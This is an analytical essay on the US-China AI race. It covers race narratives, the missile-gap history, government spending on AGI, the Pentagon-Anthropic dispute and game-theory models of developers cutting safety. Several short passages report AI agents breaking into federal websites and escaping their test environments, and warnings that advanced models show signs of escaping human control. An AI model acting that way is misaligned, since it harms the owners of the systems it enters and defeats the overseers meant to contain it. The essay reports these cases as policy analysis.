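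American politicians make similar arguments. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not burden developers. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* contends that the story of a race with China makes AI companies seem too strategically important to fail. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says the story also hinders diplomacy, because many people in American industry and government now find cooperation with China unthinkable.

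This is good evidence that the story is useful to AI companies, but it doesn't show that the story is false. Missile manufacturers would have profited from a Soviet lead whether it was real or imaginary. The companies also haven't told the story consistently. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. If they had only wanted the race as an excuse to avoid restrictions, they would have had little reason to support pacing it. Beijing dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering".

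### A warning in the party's journal

Two months later, on November 16, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a very similar warning in Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later, so publishing it was probably not one editor's mistake.

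The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. It comes last in a list of cross-border dangers, after deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control, with firm limits on what developers may do, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Much of the essay is about inequality between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan also criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and climate warnings.

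According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress. The essay appeared three days before Xi Jinping and Trump met in Shenzhen, when Beijing had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible. From what Chinese companies say, jacquesthibs concludes that they now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

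Chinese officials have worried about AI for some time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about. But they also fear AI for reasons of their own. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

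The *Qiushi* essay weakens the claim that the party sees AI only as a tool for factories. It doesn't show that the party wants to build a superintelligence, and a government that believed the warning would have a reason not to. In the models of Roussel and colleagues, fear of losing control can turn a race into a game of trust. Beijing's refusal to slow down suggests that its fear isn't yet strong enough for that, or that it sees the danger as mainly an American problem. Rapley thinks Chinese authorities take the second view and believe the Americans are free to stop if they fear their own systems.

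### The missile gap

A government that wrongly believes it is in a race can start a real one, as the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit with a rocket designed to carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only part of the country, so analysts based their estimates largely on what Soviet industry could produce if it tried.

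| Date of the American estimate | Soviet long-range missiles | For when |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 | 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |

The Soviet Union had actually deployed about four long-range missiles by September 1961. Its first model was enormous, expensive and slow to fuel, and Khrushchev had chosen to wait for a better one.

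The United States expanded its missile force in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed missile gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programs soon after he took office. Satellite photographs then showed that America was ahead, but by then the air force, the manufacturers and many in Congress were committed to a large force. The government eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

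Soviet leaders now faced a real American build-up. In 1962 they put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for their weakness in long-range ones, and by about 1970 they had more long-range missiles on land than the United States. The large Soviet force that analysts had feared in 1958 now existed, partly because that fear had led the United States to build so many missiles of its own. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. It's hard to know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built anyway.

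Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same mechanism. With their numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. Suppose B is holding back, but A's advisers put the chance of this at one in twenty. A then expects 0.5 from holding back and 1.05 from racing, so it races. Once B notices, it gets 0 from holding back and 1 from racing, so it races too, and A's intelligence service can correctly report that B is racing. Each state gets 1, when both would have got 10 by holding back.

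Something like this may already have begun with chips. American officials restricted sales to China partly because they feared what China would do with AI, and China responded with the semiconductor program that Chan describes. If Chinese companies eventually have enough chips for a serious attempt at AGI, those who warned of a race will seem to have been right.

### Waiting for proof

The usual reply is that a government can't safely wait for proof of what a rival intends, because intentions are easy to hide and can change with a new leader. Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way in 1940 about an atomic bomb that Germany never built. Caution about the evidence can also lead governments to underestimate a rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that, after the missile gap, American forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build were repeatedly too low.

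A state can safely wait if it would have time to notice a rival's build-up and respond before the rival turns it into a decisive advantage. For example, a rival might need two years to build a giant data centre and train a superior model there. If satellites reveal the site after three months and an adequate response takes a year, the state that waited has nine months to spare.

Very large data centres are hard to hide because they need a great deal of land, cooling and electricity. The United States also has about five times China's AI supercomputing power. If China had to overtake it by building more data centres, American officials would probably notice before that happened, and they could hold back for a while without much risk.

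But satellites can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They also miss computers a Chinese company rents abroad, and a better algorithm doesn't change how a building looks. If AI began to improve itself rapidly on chips a laboratory already had, there might be no visible build-up and very little time to respond. So the case against waiting is much stronger for those who expect a sudden leap in software than for those who expect progress to keep requiring more hardware.

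Chinese officials have less to guess about American intentions than American officials have to guess about China's. American companies publish their spending plans, and the American president has promised to lead in superintelligence. Even if American officials are wrong about what China wants, Chinese officials have good reason to think the United States is racing.

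## Now that AGI seems near, are governments paying for it?

Governments are paying for AI, but none has announced a crash program to build AGI. The American government pays for only a small part of the AI work in its country. The Chinese state pays for a much larger share, mostly in the form of chips and data centres. Three writers who considered the question between 2013 and 2024 expected governments to do much more.

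### Forecasts of a government takeover

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing future suffering, saw "a decent chance" that governments would build AGI first. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he argued that powerful armed forces would not leave such research in private hands indefinitely. He expected the American military to eventually confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already ahead in secret. This might not happen if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if the developers hid or moved to a country that would protect them. He also thought a government might settle for a close partnership with Google. Tomasik quoted Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who believed that governments would probably "out-resource any private company" once they got serious.

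The British investor Ian Hogarth made a broader forecast in *AI Nationalism* (2018), which listed nine measures a state can take to advance its interests in AI, from paying for research to nationalising companies. He expected states to make much more use of the measures towards the end of the list, such as blocking foreign takeovers and investments. In 2016, the US government spent $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research, while the largest technology companies spent $20–30 billion. Hogarth thought governments would spend vastly more once they realised what was at stake, and that total investment might then grow tenfold to a hundredfold.

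Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was the only one of the three to give dates. In *Situational Awareness* (2024, section IV), he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and didn't expect soldiers to take over the laboratories. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected the project to result from a growing consensus that AGI was close and a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own.

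These forecasts combine four things that a state can do separately: fund AI research or construction, buy AI as any other customer would, direct companies by ordering them to do something or forbidding it, and own AI through shares or a laboratory of its own. Funding is the best test of Gubrud's argument, because he predicted that governments would pay to get a technology they didn't yet have. A purchase shows only that officials find today's AI useful. Directing a company may cost a government nothing, and owning shares in one can make it money.

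### A Manhattan Project in name

The clearest proposal for a state program came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission's twelve members unanimously put AGI first among their main recommendations. They wanted Congress to establish "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels in American defence procurement. A chip factory must fill DX orders before others, so the rating could have put an AGI project ahead of every commercial customer.

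The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. The commission did not say how much money a crash program would need. It also offered little evidence that Beijing had a crash program of its own, which ought to have been the main reason for starting one.

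Congress didn't take up the idea of an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Two of the commissioners were still explaining it to Axios (2025) the following February, when the outlet found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China but little interest in regulating AI. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of federal AI bills lists one enacted law as of August 2026, on sexual images published without consent. The tracker leaves out many subjects, but a program that large would be hard to miss in the federal budget.

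In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its goal is to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, is to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data, and use them to train AI systems that can propose and test hypotheses. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade, in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine.

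The department's awards are also modest. In October 2026 it announced $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects, at their peaks, each took a share of GDP worth about $100 billion today. The October awards total about one four-hundredth of that.

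Washington has spent more on chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise them, largely because nearly all the most advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China might blockade or invade. Fear of a rival was certainly one motive. But Congress passed the act before ChatGPT came out, when few members were thinking about AGI, and it was at least as worried about chips for cars and fighter jets as about chips for AI.

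### The government as a customer

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Even if it had spent the full $800 million in one year, that would have been about 6 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of around $13 billion. Civilian agencies paid even less. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year's use of their models for one dollar per agency, in effect subsidising the government in the hope of selling it more later.

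The larger sums in the defence budget are for machines. For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own section of the budget. About $9.4 billion of this was for flying drones and only about $200 million for AI and automation technology itself. The next request included more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, again mostly for drones and related systems. The war in Ukraine had shown how many drones a modern war uses up, and American officers expected China to have a great many. This spending is good evidence of an arms race but not of a race to invent AGI, since a cheap drone can find a tank without a radio link using nothing like a human mind.

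### What happened when Anthropic refused

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make the AI company Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the Pentagon be able to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave the company until February 27 to agree.

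Hegseth made two threats that are hard to reconcile. One was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president compel companies to serve the national defence, which would have treated Claude as indispensable. The other was to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic still refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth applied the label, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued. In March a California judge temporarily blocked the government's main measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

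The threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest any American government has come to what Tomasik predicted, but officials drove the company away instead of taking it over. A government would be unlikely to cut itself off from one of its best AI developers if it thought a few months' lead in AI would decide the country's future. The dispute therefore suggests that Hegseth and Trump either didn't believe this or thought other companies could easily fill the gap, though they cared enough about the technology to fight over the terms.

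Officials also had little leverage over Anthropic because it could raise private money. In the same month it raised $30 billion from investors, more than twice what the Pentagon had requested for all its autonomous systems that year, while the government contract was worth at most $200 million. The physicists of 1942 had no source of money on that scale other than the government. The quarrel didn't last at the highest level, and on September 27 Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

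### Shares in the companies

In 2026, American politicians began to discuss having the government own part of AI companies. On June 5, Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist who rarely agrees with Trump, had made a similar argument days before. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

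Trump has ruled out nationalising AI companies, but when *TIME* magazine asked him about taking shares in them, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He pointed to the 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel that the government acquired in 2025, and said it had made about $60 billion on that stake.

Gubrud expected governments to spend money because they feared a rival. Trump was pleased to have made money, and Sanders wants the public to share in the profits. Neither motive has much to do with China. Government shareholdings could matter later, because a large shareholder can influence a company and may feel obliged to rescue it, but a 5 percent stake would not put the government in charge of OpenAI's research.

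### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump proposed an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, the newest branch of the American military. Graham found few details about its mission or powers (*Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*, 2026). On October 3 or 4 the AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force. Trump wanted it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

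The Super Intelligence Force is much weaker than the Space Force, to which it has been compared. Congress created the Space Force by law in 2019 and gave it about $29 billion in 2025. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the new body has no budget and no powers granted by Congress. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, but it can't fund a laboratory or give companies orders.

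Its members can do so separately, through the jobs they already have. The four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. So far they form a committee, but they are probably the people Trump would need to involve if he ever decided on a large AGI project.

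On September 29 Trump signed an order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His promises to lead the world in super intelligence are therefore best read as promises to lead in AI generally.

### Chinese public money

Chinese public money is harder to add up, because it comes from investment funds, state-owned companies, banks and hundreds of local governments. Chan calls China's approach "full-stack", since it covers chips, computing, models and the products that use them. The biggest funds are for chips. In 2024 the finance ministry and state banks set up a third national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In January 2025 that fund helped start a fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI companies. Managers invest such funds over many years, so these amounts are not annual spending.

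Chinese local governments have supported individual developers. In March 2025 Zhipu, one of the laboratories that talk openly about AGI, received 1 billion yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou and smaller sums from Zhuhai and Chengdu. They also subsidise compute. Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting it, and some inland provinces have cut electricity bills by as much as half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

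In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were helping leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. Both committees want Congress to treat Chinese models as a threat, so they had reason to stress the state's role, but the evidence from the cities supports their conclusion. Private investors matter in China too. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early work, and Zhipu raised more than $500 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

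In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used a broad definition of an AI firm and estimated that Chinese government venture funds invested $184 billion in more than 9,600 such firms between 2000 and 2023. These funds spread their investments across more of the country than private investors did. That makes sense for a government that wants jobs and AI in every province, whereas a crash program would be more concentrated.

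Some of China's public spending on AI was wasted. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that local governments and companies had announced more than 500 data centre projects in the previous two years, and that by some Chinese accounts up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was sitting idle. Many of the data centres were in the wrong place or had chips unsuited to the work customers wanted. Total Chinese public spending may therefore be a poor measure of how much that money has helped anyone get closer to AGI.

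### The sums side by side

The table compares public and private spending in 2025, the latest full year. The American public figure combines about $3 billion for federal AI research with the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI, and some research may appear in both. The data on American companies comes from *Tom's Hardware*. The Chinese figures are Bank of America forecasts from June 2025.

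| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government | About $5 billion for AI research and military AI | Up to $56 billion in capital spending on AI |
| Companies | About $410 billion in capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $24 billion in capital spending by the largest internet companies |
| Company spending for each government dollar | About $80 | About 40 cents |

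The four American companies alone spent about 1.3 percent of US GDP, more than three times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. That spending is large enough to count as a crash program, and shareholders and lenders are paying for it.

The two columns don't measure quite the same things. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, and some of Amazon's goes to warehouses and delivery vans. The American public figure is mostly for research, so it leaves out the chip subsidies and most spending on drones. The American government's fiscal year begins in October. The companies build many of their data centres abroad. The same money can appear in both columns, because a government grant or purchase may later pay for a company's servers. The Chinese forecast probably counts some spending by state-owned companies as public, though American accountants would call it business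 investment. A dollar also buys more construction work in China, but it doesn't buy more of the Nvidia chips smuggled into the country.

This comparison also leaves out secret programs. The Manhattan Project was secret, and Congress funded it without knowing what it was for. But US intelligence agencies together requested a little over $100 billion for 2025, and hiding an AGI program as large as the Manhattan Project in that budget would have taken nearly all of it. A secret program costing one or two billion dollars is quite possible, but it wouldn't change the comparison.

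These problems are too small to close a gap of eighty to one. The Chinese ratio is much less certain, because it depends on one bank's forecast and on an unclear distinction between state and private companies. In the two countries combined, private spending is still about seven times public spending.

### What this does to the funding argument

In its simple form, the argument that governments spend little on AGI while it looks distant and a great deal once it looks near is wrong about the United States. The order was closer to the reverse. Governments paid for much of the early research on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, when few investors saw any use for it, and companies took over as the results improved. DARPA supported AI for decades, and from 2004 a research body funded by the Canadian government backed Geoffrey Hinton and a small group of colleagues whose work later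 made the technology succeed.

Hogarth correctly predicted that investment would grow, but the growth came from companies rather than governments. Companies' spending has risen more than tenfold since 2016, to a level he thought would require governments to contribute. The predictions at the end of his list were more accurate, since the United States has restricted both chip sales to China and American investment in Chinese AI companies. Altman's prediction that governments would outspend private companies has so far been wrong in the United States, partly because he has raised so much money himself.

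One defence of the argument is that governments also support the companies indirectly, so figures for direct support understate the governments' effort. Tax breaks are the best example. Under a law of July 2025, American companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once, instead of over several years. If a company would otherwise deduct the cost of a server in five equal yearly parts, this is worth about 2 percent of the price, assuming a 21 percent tax rate and a 5 percent interest rate. If all $410 billion had qualified, the companies would have gained about $8 billion. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax, an exemption that cost Virginia nearly $1 billion in 2023.

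Indirect help probably exceeds the federal AI research budget, but it covers only a few percent of what the companies spend. The tax law also applies to equipment such as tractors and bakery ovens, so it is very unlikely that Congress passed it out of fear of Chinese AGI. Faster permits and restrictions on China's chip supply are better evidence of rivalry, and they cost the Treasury very little. These measures support Gubrud's prediction that governments will compete over a technology within reach, but not the prediction that they will pay for it.

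Gubrud was partly right, in that he expected industry to be heavily involved, but he also expected governments to coordinate the effort. In the United States, companies began it, chose the methods and raised the money, then went to Washington for electricity and permits. Gubrud expected fear to drive the effort, but the promise of profit has driven it instead. He did not anticipate that investors would accept years of enormous losses in the hope of owning the first AGI.

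China fits his argument better, because the American chip restrictions acted much like the compelling threat he had in mind. But China would have reason to want its own chips even if AGI were impossible.

Governments may still step in, and Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2028 hasn't passed. He compares AI with Covid. In February 2020 American officials were playing down the virus, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. Early American work on the atomic bomb also got very little money until shortly before the government committed to the project.

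Some of his conditions have already been met without the result he expected. The heads of Nvidia and OpenAI have declared that AGI is here. In September 2026 reports emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into federal websites, the kind of shock he described. Trump responded by threatening the company with penalties, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Six technology companies and executives signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timeline. Nobody proposed merging the laboratories. A worse incident might produce a different reaction, but unless someone specifies how bad it would have to be, the prediction can never be shown to be wrong.

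A more likely reason for the US government to start paying is that private investors might stop. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee some of the borrowing for data centres. She withdrew the remark within hours, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. That position was easy to hold while private money was plentiful. If the money ran out with China a few months behind, the government would have to choose between paying for the next generation of data centres and giving up its lead, a choice no American administration has yet faced.

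## Does racing make the builders take more risk?

Racing probably makes AI developers take more risk. Mathematical models give clear reasons to expect this, but the evidence from developers' conduct is thinner and harder to interpret. In the United States, companies pay for most of the work, so they decide how long to test an AI system and whether to release it. The government influences those decisions mainly through the rules it imposes or chooses not to impose.

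### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects things like its talent and money, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

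The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6, while another has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.1. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.2 and 0.4, so the less capable and more reckless team wins, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

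A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Some real rivals might even prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but Armstrong and colleagues leave this out.

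Capabilities in the model are also spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, *m*. A team can often win by taking more risk when *m* is small, but when *m* is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a safety level *s* that none of them would want to change if all the others chose it too. Each team would win with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, *d*:

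1. The cut changes the result only if the team's capability was less than *d* below its best rival's. Because capabilities spread evenly, the chance of this is about *d*/*m*, however many rivals there are.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Each extra win therefore gains it *se*, and the cut gains it *dse*/*m* on average.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *d*. This costs it *d*/*n* on average.
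4. The team has no reason to change when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, and *s* = *m*/(*ne*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result, but write µ for *m*.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it expects to bear less of the risk it creates, while cutting safety still improves its chances of winning by just as much.

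The teams would all do better if they could agree on full safety. With two teams, each would get 0.5 on average instead of 0.25, and with five, each would get 0.2 instead of 0.04. But any team that expected the others to keep the agreement could gain by cutting its own safety a little, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams choose full safety. Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies that promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI, so that the losers also have something to gain. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

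### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1, again capped at 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, each chooses half its own capability. A strong team is careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one takes large risks to stay in the race. The more capable team still wins, but if both are weak, the winner will have taken very few precautions.

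When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level just under 0.2, and would do so because it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is only 0.05 ahead chooses 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95 percent.

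The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams that don't know where they stand in the race never create more danger than teams that do. A team that doesn't know its position has to consider that it might be well ahead, in which case cutting safety would add danger without any benefit. Once it learns that a rival is close behind, it loses that reason for caution. A team that learns it is far ahead can become more careful, but only up to full safety. In the third row, teams that don't know their positions are already completely safe,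 so knowing can only increase the danger.

The last row shows that publishing everyone's capability can still be safer than letting each team know only its own, if losing doesn't matter too much to the teams. Adding teams, which usually raises the risk, can also lower it. When each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams it is very unlikely that all of them are weak.

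AI developers should not necessarily hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to agree on restraint. In their model, teams also choose only once, while real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to hold to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is doing so.

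### Prizes, laggards and close finishes

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance, but Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), let teams decide whether to enter. In their model every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the main prize, so only the most competitive teams take part. They conclude that the number of teams racing for AGI will probably never be very large.

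A smaller prize along the way changes this. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 and the research costs 30. A team with a 20 percent chance of winning expects 20 back, so it stays out. If it could also count on earning 15 from intermediate products, it would expect 35 and might enter. Naudé and Dimitri find that such intermediate prizes make it more likely that somebody succeeds, which makes public control more urgent. They suggest taxing AI to reduce what the winner gains, and using government purchases to encourage cooperation. Their result describes the years since 2020 fairly well, because companies now have products to sell long before anyone builds AGI.

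In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are bitter rivals and the trailing state is fairly capable, it may use the technology before catching up. Safety research by the leader would then do little to reduce the total risk unless its rival could also use the results.

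Even safety research that every team can use may fail to make the race safer. In the example where two ignorant teams each choose 0.5, suppose someone discovers a method that makes any AI safer by 0.2 without slowing its developers. Each team's best level of other precautions is then 0.3. The total is still 0.5, so the teams go faster but their AIs are no safer. If researchers instead find a way for each precaution to slow a team down only 80 percent as much as before, the teams choose 0.625 and the chance of disaster falls to 37.5 percent. This suggests that reducing how much precautions slow developers down should be a research priority.

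The danger of a race also depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for races in which a team that is slightly ahead is only slightly more likely to win. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. They also find that when every state's capability is revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. On balance, they conclude that it is safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each state to know only its own, except when small leads are very decisive.

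This conflicts less with the older model than it seems to, because that model assumes the most decisive kind of race, in which the highest score always wins. How dangerous it is to publish information about AI progress therefore depends on whether a slight lead would decide the race. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage has more reason to worry about such publication than someone who expects years of competition over products.

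A mistaken belief about a rival can also increase the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The American fear of a German atomic bomb was an error of this kind.

### Do the assumptions fit companies or states?

No real competitor matches all these assumptions. The table compares the main ones with AI companies and with the United States and China.

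| Assumption | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor chooses its own safety level | Fits well | Fits poorly, unless the state runs the project |
| One winner takes the prize | Fits poorly, since several sell similar models | Fits only if AI brings a decisive advantage |
| Losing may be almost as bad as a disaster | Fits some founders and investors | Fits governments that fear domination |
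| Competitors know each other's capability | Fits released models, but not those still in the laboratory | Fits poorly |
| Safety costs speed | Fits in part, since customers also want reliable products | Fits in part |
| A disaster harms everyone equally | Fits only the worst disasters | Fits only the worst disasters |

Companies fit the basic mechanism better because they choose their own precautions and there are more of them. But losing may matter less to them than to states. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, so it would share in the profits if Anthropic won. A company also pays for its own smaller failures through lawsuits and lost customers, which gives it a reason for caution that isn't in the model.

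States also differ from the teams in that a state can set a minimum safety level for every company under its control. This would remove most of the danger from competition among its own companies. But a government might refuse for fear that a foreign company would then win, so a race among states could keep it from stopping the race among its companies.

The most worrying assumption about states is that enmity between them is high. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials in a future AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Racing would probably also encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the dangers.

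Officials do not always think this way, even in wartime. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, whose committee had helped to persuade Roosevelt to build the bomb, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. According to Buck, he would have ended the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million, which is far below a double-digit percentage risk. But he said this long afterwards, and he never had to make the choice, because Hans Bethe's calculations soon convinced the physicists that the danger wasn't real.

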